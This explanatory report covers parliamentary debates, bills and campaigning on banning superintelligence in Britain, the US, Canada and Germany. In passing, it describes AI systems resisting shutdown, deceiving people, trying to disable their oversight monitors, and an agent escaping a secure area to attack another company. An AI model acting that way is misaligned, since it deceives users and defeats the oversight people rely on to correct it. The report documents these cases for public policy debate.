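# Superintelligence in National Parliaments: Debates, Bills and Calls for a Ban

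## What superintelligence means and how a parliament takes up a subject

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental work. In September 2026 legislators in two countries proposed bans on it. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British House of Commons, introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington.

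Neither bill had its government's support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel, and that the government called the bill the wrong approach. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

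Bills in that position rarely become law. They matter mainly as a sign of how seriously legislators take the subject. That is hard to judge without knowing what the sponsors fear, exactly what they want and how much effort each parliamentary step takes.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence usually means AI more advanced than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly equals human ability across most mental tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes both as theoretical, though this may now be arguable for AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that when OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

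In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Tarassenko, a peer without a party, described a finer scale from a Google DeepMind paper (Hansard, 2026). A level 1 system matches an unskilled person, and a level 5 system outperforms every human. The scale also separates narrow AI, built for one job, from general AI. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts how proteins fold, is already superhuman at that task. Tarassenko put general AI at level 1 then, and expected the next generation of models to reach a higher level. The two bills use their own legal definitions.

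Recursive self-improvement is one route from human-level AI to superintelligence. A system good enough at AI research could improve its own algorithms and design a better successor, which would then do the same. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned in the same debate that this cycle might run too fast for people to step in. Experts disagree about how near superintelligence is. Tarassenko contrasted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who thinks the danger is close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is far off and does not expect it to come from language models.

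Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. This could happen, the argument goes, because developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply read off what goals a system has picked up. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so a capable system might learn to gather influence and resist shutdown even though nobody intended it. If the system were also better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, people might be unable to regain control, and if its goals left no room for human survival, the result could be extinction. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, described a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case.

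Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and reviews of expert opinion that range from 5% to 20%. Nobody can check these estimates against a record, because such an outcome has never happened, but they do show that some people within the field are worried. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has questioned whether human institutions are mature enough for the power AI will bring. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who opened the debate, explained that such people keep building because each company feels it must go faster as its rivals do.

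Misuse, in which a person controls an AI and uses it to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, is a separate danger. Sobel wants a ban because he thinks no one would control a superintelligent system. He argued in PoliticsHome that such a system would not be a weapon that a country could own, and would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else.

### Four demands that are easy to confuse

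A **permanent prohibition** has no end date and no condition that lifts it. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose one on superintelligence, though a later Congress could repeal the law.

A **conditional prohibition** stays in force until somebody shows that certain conditions hold. The best-known example is the public statement of October 2025, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signers want no development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will happen "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence, and the ban could last for ever if they never meet it. The statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree. The organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with their position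 and 5% support for the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* on the blog thezvi.

A **temporary pause**, or moratorium, stops work until a set date or an expected event. It can closely resemble a conditional prohibition, but it usually applies to the systems that companies are building now, and its supporters expect it to end. The American bill also contains a pause. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a halt to advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. The sponsors present this as holding companies to their word. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, if its safeguards failed to keep up with them, and OpenAI and Meta have made similar promises.

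**Ordinary safety regulation** lets companies build AI systems, subject to tests, licences, reporting duties or liability. The British government takes this approach, with existing regulators overseeing most AI at the point of use. Tarassenko's suggestion that ministers consider legally requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute also fits this category. The institute now relies on companies' consent for access.

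The January debate in the Lords shows how easily these demands are confused. Hunt's question on the order paper was about an international moratorium. In his speech he asked for safeguards so that development would proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner", which is closer to regulation, and then for a moratorium and an international agreement. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, also Labour, teased him for hiding his purpose behind "a rather confusing title". Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, wanted superintelligence prohibited. Tarassenko thought a moratorium could not be enforced. The number of speakers "in favour of a ban" would depend heavily on which of the four demands were counted as a ban.

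### What a legislator can do, from a signature to a law

The British Parliament, or Westminster, has an elected House of Commons, whose members are MPs, and an unelected House of Lords, whose members are peers. Ministers sit in one or the other. In the United States, the constitution bars members of Congress from serving in the president's cabinet. Petersen's *Parliament and Congress* (2005), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, describes many of the procedural differences between the House of Commons and the House of Representatives. The most important for this report is that British legislators can often make a minister answer in person, while American legislators have no question time for doing so.

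| Act | Who may start it at Westminster | Must the British government respond? | In Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement or letter | Any MP or peer | No | The same |
| Ask a question | Any backbencher (a member who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson) | Yes, a minister answers | No question time; members write letters or question officials at hearings |
| Table a motion | Any backbench MP, as an "early day motion" | No | Any member may offer a resolution that states an opinion |
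| Hold a debate | A backbencher who wins a ballot or a committee's approval | Yes, a minister replies | Members make floor speeches; no official replies |
| Run an inquiry | A select committee | Yes, in writing, by convention within two months | Committees hold hearings; majority-party members chair them |
| Introduce a bill | A backbench MP or a peer | Not at introduction | Any member, as often as they like |
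| Win a vote | The bill's sponsor, who in practice needs government help to find time | Ministers take a position in debate | Both chambers must pass the same text, which then goes to the president |

An MP's signature on a motion can mean little. An early day motion is a proposal for debate with no date set, and MPs debate very few of them, according to UK Parliament's *What are Early day motions?* MPs use them to put a view on record and collect signatures. Holden Bates (2026) counted 50,849 early day motions between 1989 and 2019, with nearly two million signatures. The average MP in the data had signed more than 1,100. Only six or seven motions in a typical session get more than 200 signatures.

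Asking a question is a little harder, because places are limited. Ministers take oral questions in the Commons on four days a week, in an order drawn at random, and answer thousands more in writing. Members can also use a question to return to something a minister has said. Hansard (2026) records that on 3 February 2026 the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones quoted back to the government a minister's words from the debate five days earlier.

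A debate gives more room to discuss a subject, but few members need to attend. MPs hold many of their debates in Westminster Hall rather than the main chamber, and three members are enough for a sitting there. The motion is neutral (the House "has considered" a matter), and members cannot vote on it there, according to UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates*. Peers can use a "question for short debate", as Hunt did. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had used one three weeks earlier to raise superintelligence in Grand Committee, a sitting of the Lords outside the chamber, as Hansard (2026) shows. On 29 January most speakers had about four minutes each.

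A select committee is a cross-party group of backbenchers that examines a department or a theme. During an inquiry, which takes months, it publishes terms of reference, invites written evidence, questions witnesses and reports. It cannot compel ministers to appear. Chairs usually try for unanimity because a unanimous report carries more weight across parties, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, which adds that the government often replies late. In June 2026, for example, an MP complained that a health department reply was two months overdue, according to Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*.

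A bill from a backbencher or a peer outside government is a private member's bill. In the Commons there are three kinds. Early in each session a ballot picks 20 MPs, whose bills have first call on the 13 Fridays set aside for such business. A presentation bill needs only notice, and its sponsor makes no speech. Sobel used the third kind, the Ten Minute Rule. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* (2022) describes how it works:

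1. The MP gets one of the slots after question time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber is busy. There is one a day, and party managers share them out.
2. The MP speaks for up to ten minutes. An opponent may then speak for about as long.
3. If anyone objects, the House votes on whether to allow the bill in. Otherwise it goes through without a vote, and this counts as its first reading.
4. The MP names a date for second reading, and the bill joins a queue.

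Second reading is the debate on a bill's principles, and MPs can vote the bill down at the end of it. A bill with no printed text by then can go no further. The Hansard Society says there is rarely time to consider these bills beyond their introduction. The slot is useful mainly for the speech and the publicity. An outside group can draft the bill for the MP. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, drew up Sobel's bill.

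Introducing a bill is even easier in the House of Representatives. Members can introduce as many as they like, and each bill goes automatically to a committee, where it usually stays unless the committee endorses it. The number of cosponsors, members who formally add their names to a colleague's bill, is therefore an early measure of support, and a committee vote for the bill is a much stronger one. At Westminster, the corresponding obstacle is parliamentary time, most of which the government controls. Its whips, the party managers, can also tell MPs how to vote and punish those who disobey.

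### From the 2023 letters to the 2025 statement

The recent public appeals began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. It was easier to sign than the letter because it did not ask for a ban, a pause or any particular law.

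Legislators at first raised the theme only in passing. At a Senate hearing that same May, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read OpenAI's Sam Altman one of Altman's own old warnings about superhuman machine intelligence and human survival, then moved on to jobs. *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* (Brown, 2023) records that Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords in November 2023. The bill proposed regulating AI, not forbidding it.

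By September 2025 an American bill referred to superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a federal testing programme that would assess, among other things, systems able to match or exceed human cognition across most domains and to modify themselves to escape human control. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill went to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September. The call for a prohibition came out in October. Foster told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it by late January, and she cited it when she asked ministers to lead international efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

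## How campaigners brought lawmakers to the subject: briefings, statements and letters

Many legislators first heard about superintelligence in a private meeting, not from the public statement of October 2025. ControlAI, the group that drafted Sobel's bill, has been asking British parliamentarians for such meetings since late 2024 and has since done the same in Canada, Germany and the United States. Andrea Miotti is the nonprofit's founder and chief executive, and *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts its team at fewer than 15 people. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and they believe that no country will accept the sacrifices this requires until its decision-makers understand the danger.

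### From a cold email to a draft bill

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how it made some. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, first approached members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so the team began writing to other members too. Parliamentarians get far more mail than they can answer, so the team kept writing when one or two emails got no reply. Nobody got angry, and some members were grateful for the reminders.

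A member who agrees to meet gets a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two advisers. The advisers assume almost no knowledge of AI. Of the first 70 or so parliamentarians, 80 to 85% knew it mainly from occasional chatbot use, and their small offices had nobody with time to study it. The advisers start with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and its list of signatories, because a member who might doubt a stranger's claim about extinction will take it more seriously from Hinton or Altman. Then they explain that the signatories worry about loss of control, and describe tests in which some systems schemed against their instructions. They also bring polls and newspaper articles, and point out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

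One objection from members is that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. The advisers answer that scientists with no such interest have given the same warning, and that some employees risked shares worth millions of dollars to speak out. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking in return whether boards always work that well.

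The advisers then ask the member to sign a public statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. García Martínez wants a signature because parliamentarians are polite and rarely call a meeting a waste of time, so the team learns more from what members do after the meeting than from what they say during it.

Campaigners offer help with parliamentary work last. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a member who interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem. Since then, García Martínez has brought up practical steps earlier. ControlAI offers members advice on debates, amendments and legislation. It advised on an amendment about emergency shutdown powers that Sobel and other MPs tabled in March 2026, and it used its website to invite any willing parliamentarian to table a bill it had written.

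The group also runs a web tool that helps people write to their legislators. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used it to send over 160,000 messages. The tool seems to have won few signatures directly in Britain. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, credits it with between five and ten. This is not an outside audit, because lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a network that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and took part of the data from ControlAI.

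### How many of those briefed signed

By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea. ControlAI put the number of lawmakers briefed by June at more than 300. It reports that Samuel Buteau, formerly a researcher at the Montreal AI institute Mila, briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026. Lobbied's *Samuel Buteau*, a page of Canadian lobbying data, lists 20 people he contacted from 23 to 26 February, which makes that figure plausible.

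| Country | Briefings | Signatories | Share of those briefed who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026 | 125 | 48.5%, leaving out people who signed without a meeting |
| Canada | More than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months | 16 by name, or more than 30 with the Bloc Québécois's MPs | About 13% by name, or at least a quarter with the Bloc |
| Germany | No separate figure | 1 in late April 2026 | Unknown |
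| United States | 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by May 2026 | No comparable list | Not applicable |

In Britain, the share of meetings that led to a signature rose from one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two (48.5%) a year later. Dividing all 125 signatories by the 160 meetings would overstate the rate, at 78%, because some members signed by email or before their meeting began. If the 48.5% rate holds for all 160 meetings, they produced about 78 signatures, and nearly 50 came some other way. Both rates leave out members who never answered an email, who were probably harder to persuade than those who accepted a meeting.

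According to García Martínez, the campaign was slow to win its first supporter, grew steadily to 40 or 50, and then grew faster as members introduced their colleagues. In this account, the message was spreading "faster and faster" by early 2026. Signatures came more slowly after December 2025, though the description may be true of speeches and questions. The campaign passed 100 supporters that month, after about a year, at an average of about eight a month. It then gained about five a month until May. In late July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125".

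The British total also includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster unless they also sit there. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

In Canada, most of the signatures may have come through one person. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* has the fullest list, with 16 names, including Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the MPs of the pro-independence Bloc Québécois. The figure of more than 30 makes sense only if it includes the rest of the Bloc's MPs, and some of them may never have had a briefing. Several of the other named signatories certainly had contact with ControlAI. Buteau's records include Senator Colin Deacon and the Conservative Joël Godin in February, the Liberals Jonathan Wilkinson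 and Steven Guilbeault in March, and the Liberal Judy Sgro in late May.

### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The British statement is four sentences long. Its signatories agree that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They also agree that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They want the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

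The statement calls for ordinary safety regulation, not a ban, although people confuse such demands with one another. A member could sign it while hoping that a well-regulated company will one day build superintelligence. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place", and serious investment in Britain's own AI. Signing the statement therefore does not show that any of the 125 signatories supports a ban.

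The statement's request was deliberately mild. García Martínez says the statement was meant to raise awareness and gather a coalition, and that the advisers moved on to the case for prohibition as members came to understand the problem. Some politicians publicly supported prohibition. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for an international prohibition, despite the word "regulation" in its headline. Its author, a Labour politician, had already signed an open letter calling for one.

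MPs and their staff who saw ControlAI's draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 members did. The wording may have helped, because signatories confirm only the fact that eminent people have given this warning, and do not have to judge whether it is right.

The Canadian statement is much stronger. Its signatories define superintelligent AI as able to compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability. They want protection from it to be a national security priority, and want Canada to negotiate a treaty prohibiting its development, with a "trust but verify" regime in which countries check on one another. They do not commit themselves to a Canadian law, or to any particular course if other countries refuse.

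The Canadian text also overstates what the experts said. The 2023 statement called for treating extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Canadian text, the same kinds of experts have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk.

ControlAI launched the Canadian campaign with more than 30 MPs and senators, days before the federal government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The strategy came out on 4 June 2026, and the NDP (2026), a left-wing opposition party, responded the same day. The list of signatories has the Bloc, Liberals, Conservatives, an independent MP and seven senators, but no New Democrats. Champoux's signature is unusual because it committed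 a whole parliamentary party. In Britain, members have signed individually and no party has joined.

The **German** statement is almost a copy of the Canadian one. On 27 April 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany referred to protecting Germans but said that "Canada should negotiate" the treaty. The same page invited members of the House of Lords to sign and mentioned a draft bill that ControlAI had presented to 10 Downing Street. It is unclear whether the group has since corrected the page. The only supporter listed was Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag, the German parliament. He may well have signed a correct version, since the mistake looks like a web editor's. Still, the error shows that the national statements come from a shared template, so similar wording in two countries is not evidence that their legislators reached the same view independently.

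Signatories to these texts let their name, and usually their photograph, appear on a public web page, but they don't have to vote, speak or table anything. Signing was harder for the first few, who had no colleagues to point to, and it gets easier with each new name.

### The letter to Andy Burnham

Signing the letter of 11 September 2026 was a bigger commitment, because the signatories were asking Burnham to support a bill already before Parliament. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter, which ControlAI published. They also wanted the prime minister to seek an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a threat to national and international security.

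Stan reports that 15 former ministers signed the letter, as did Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and Baroness Foster. The former ministers give the letter some authority, since they know how governments work. They are also freer than serving ministers, who cannot publicly back a bill the government opposes.

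More than 70 names is a large number compared with the 93 Westminster members who had signed the milder statement by May. If most of the 70 came from that group, ControlAI had persuaded many of its supporters to move from regulation to a ban in a few months, but had found few new ones.

The government turned down the bill, but Burnham later took up a version of the international request. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that on 30 November the prime minister told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue this through its G20 presidency. The plan covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, but not a ban. The signatories had asked for the G20 to be used, though the government might have chosen it anyway because it was about to chair the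 group.

### Other groups and their money

The Future of Life Institute also contributed by organising the October 2025 statement, and two of its leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, gave evidence to Canadian parliamentarians in the same series of hearings as ControlAI's staff. Lord Hunt has acknowledged the influence of such groups. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published a few weeks after the January debate, cites the coalition behind the call for a prohibition and names ControlAI.

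PauseAI, which wants an international pause on the most advanced AI, relies more on volunteers. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. PauseAI's materials also help people lobby on their own. Torres (2026), which draws on resources from PauseAI and ControlAI, offers volunteers in the United States a briefing paper and a one-page crib sheet for a 30-minute meeting, with answers to common objections.

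ControlAI's money is hard to trace to its source. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is among its backers, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), ControlAI's American arm declared between 110,001 and 120,000 euros in gifts for February to December 2025, and a single large donor, Secure Future Research. Canadian lobbying records list Secure Future Research Ltd as the company that does business as ControlAI, so the German entry seems to show one part of the group paying another, and does not show who originally gave the money.

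ControlAI's interests have changed. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* links the group's earlier work in Washington to three bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). ControlAI now says it does not support policies that fail to address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres.

### Whether the attention is manufactured

A sceptic could say that ControlAI created the interest it now reports, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. By the group's own account, it often meets legislators who have never heard of the risk and leaves with their support. It wrote the statements they sign and the bill that Sobel introduced. In its *2025 Impact report*, it also takes credit for having "sparked" the two Lords debates of January 2026. If that is right, the statements, debates and bill are partly the results of one campaign, with about three people working on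 the British Parliament, rather than separate signs of concern.

The usual reply is that most subjects reach a parliament this way, because legislators cannot study everything and outside groups compete to tell them what matters. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and collected 412 MPs' signatures on an early day motion. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Policy also changed after the People's Pledge campaign, which in about a year won the backing of 87 MPs for a referendum on membership of the European Union, helped by a sympathetic press and public.

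This shows that attention prompted by a campaign can be substantive, but not that it usually lasts, because lgonza chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns. Zero Hour, which lgonza considers the closest match to ControlAI, is a less encouraging example. It signed up 192 MPs and 54 peers in support of a climate and nature bill over about five and a half years, far more than ControlAI has, yet MPs put the bill aside in January 2025. ControlAI has recruited faster, though by less than lgonza's totals suggest. Excluding members of devolved legislatures, it gained about 70 parliamentarians a year, compared with Zero Hour's 45.

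Companies lobby too. lgonza counted the meetings about AI that British ministers held from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and found 530 with the industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. These figures somewhat understate ControlAI's relative lobbying effort, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers. Still, if outside pressure discredits concern about superintelligence, it must also discredit much of the government's enthusiasm for AI.

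The objection applies most strongly to the signature counts. A member who signs after a 45-minute presentation from one side has shown that the argument is persuasive, or at least respectable, but may not have thought about it since. About half of those briefed declined, so signing is more than a courtesy, but it is also one of the things that take a legislator the least effort.

The case that campaigners brought lawmakers to the subject is weaker where interest followed events. García Martínez accepts that the campaign was helped by the visible speed of AI progress and by deepfakes, which made some members doubt whether existing law was adequate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Berger complained to Ahmed about how little coverage this received. In Washington, Senator Hawley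 sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices for about a year by then and could have influenced him, but in September 2025 Hawley had proposed federal tests for AI that might escape human control, and he would probably have asked anyway.

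## Questions, motions and debates in the chamber

Unlike signing a statement, raising superintelligence in a debate means defending a position to colleagues who may disagree. Six proceedings in the British Parliament between December 2025 and July 2026 show how such debates went. Four were in the House of Lords, all within four weeks, and nobody mentioned superintelligence in the last of the six.

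| Date | Proceeding | Subject | Members who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Westminster Hall debate, Commons | That the House "has considered AI safety" | 20 MPs: 10 Labour, 4 independent, 3 Liberal Democrat, 1 Conservative, 1 Democratic Unionist, 1 Plaid Cymru |
| 8 January 2026 | Grand Committee debate, Lords | How ministers will keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given a warning from the head of MI5 | 13 peers: 6 Conservative, 2 Labour, 1 Liberal Democrat, 1 Green, 3 of no party |
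| 26 January 2026 | Oral question, Lords | Superintelligent AI | 7 peers: 3 Labour, 2 Conservative, 1 Liberal Democrat, 1 of no party |
| 29 January 2026 | Short debate, Lords | Plans for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI | 11 peers: 3 Labour, 2 Conservative, 2 Liberal Democrat, 3 of no party, 1 bishop |
| 3 February 2026 | Oral question, Lords | When superintelligence will arrive, and its effect on Britain | 8 peers: 3 Labour, 2 Conservative, 1 Liberal Democrat, 2 of no party |
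| 16 July 2026 | Oral question, Lords | AI legislation | 10 peers; full party breakdown not found |

The numbers include the minister who replied, but not members who only kept order or tried unsuccessfully to speak. Many peers took part in more than one debate. The four Lords proceedings in January and February involved 27 different peers, including two ministers.

### A Commons debate about AI safety in general

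Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the Westminster Hall debate with help from two people at PauseAI. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, shows that only four of the 20 members mentioned superintelligence. Most used their three minutes on other harms, including chatbots that encourage suicide, scams with cloned voices, sexual deepfakes and the pirating of novels. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI replica that was meant to answer constituents' queries but had made more work than it saved.

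Mohamed began with AI companies' stated aim of exceeding the best human minds in every field, and their use of AI to speed up their own research. Mohamed then listed cases in which AI systems had deceived people, including CICERO, which Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy and which made alliances and broke them when that helped it win. Mohamed took such cases as early signs of systems acting beyond their instructions. Mohamed warned of a possible end to the human species, but made the fairly modest request for an AI bill with support from all parties and perhaps a select committee on AI.

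Ben Lake, of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, was the only speaker to call for a ban on superintelligence until people could understand and control it. Lake cited tests by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models, in which an OpenAI model tried to mislead users and switch off the mechanisms that monitored it. The ban would work only if the United States and China joined, Lake said. Lake argued that Britain, which had brought the main AI powers together at Bletchley Park in 2023, could do so again and this time put safety ahead of growth.

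Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, made the main opposing argument, that it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. He wanted Britain and its allies to be able to counter the AI systems of countries that ignore the rules. His argument was aimed at the condition Lake had attached to the ban. Both accepted that a ban would need rivals to comply, but neither discussed how one country could check what another was building.

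The minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated that the government prefers to regulate AI where it is used, so that a health regulator, for example, deals with AI in hospitals. Narayan would not speculate about new legislation. When answering Lake, the minister listed Britain's work with allies at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, but did not mention superintelligence or a ban.

### Four exchanges in the Lords, January and February 2026

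Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January was much more clearly about superintelligence. In his question, Fairfax cited a recent warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which made it harder for a minister to treat the subject as science fiction. He then called on the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and lead work on an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

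ControlAI evidently helped with the timing and content of this debate. Fairfax, who sponsored it, thanked the group for help with the speech, and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, also mentioned its briefings. But Fairfax's interest in the subject is much older than the campaign. It came from a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and Fairfax recalled raising the same worries in the House as a hereditary peer in their twenties.

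Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, gave the most practical speech for a ban. He wanted to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to control it, and suggested where a government could apply the ban. The most advanced systems run on special chips in very large data centres, some of them in Britain, and few suppliers can provide the machines needed to make those chips. Goldsmith said a government could watch who gets the chips and require data centres to have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do.

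No speaker argued against a ban. Baroness Bennett, a Green, came closest when she doubted the premise, saying that more and more experts think language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. She spent most of her speech on what happens to a society that depends on AI when the power fails. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, thought the danger Fairfax described was real but that people had mistaken its cause. She argued that AI will escape control because people build systems for which nobody is responsible and in which nobody can intervene in time, and that the government was adding to the problem by relying on American suppliers.

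Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed an inquiry into what AI ought to do, rather than a ban or ordinary regulation, because the AI Security Institute studies only what AI can do. Her model was the inquiry into human embryology that the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982. It recommended that scientists should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, although at the time they could keep them alive for only about two days. That limit has lasted for 40 years. Harding's idea appealed to peers on both sides of the argument over a moratorium. Hunt cited it three weeks later in support of British leadership on a moratorium, while Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium unenforceable, preferred an inquiry.

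Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2030 but that nobody could be sure. Without a shared scientific understanding, he said, the government might underreact to threats or overcorrect and harm innovation. He did not answer any of Fairfax's three demands. When the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulation at the point of use exempted the developers of general AI, Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Speaking personally, he also doubted that one AI bill could cover everything. His response was more candid than the usual reply, since it suggested that ministers had not yet ruled out regulating the models themselves.

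Leong was less forthcoming on 22 January. Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, asked how the country was preparing for the risks and opportunities of rapidly advancing AI, and Leong first talked about computing power, start-ups and skills, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

On 26 January Hunt asked about superintelligence by name, in an exchange included in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether it was achievable, and that the AI Security Institute would look out for any path towards it. Hunt asked the government to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Nobody asked for a ban. Clement-Jones asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies that develop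 the most powerful models, and 18 months later there was neither a bill nor a consultation. Lloyd would not speculate on future legislation. Lord Browne, a Labour peer, made the economic argument that a lack of rules can hold innovation back when everyone expects rules to come later.

The debate of 29 January on an international moratorium was the fullest argument about a ban in any of the six proceedings. According to Hansard, the House was evenly divided. Hunt, Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster asked for a moratorium or a prohibition, and Clement-Jones had signed an international call for one. The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president. Tarassenko and Lord Patel, who belong to no party, said a moratorium would not work,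 and the Conservative Lord Markham opposed a one-sided moratorium. Lord Stevenson wanted an assurance that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

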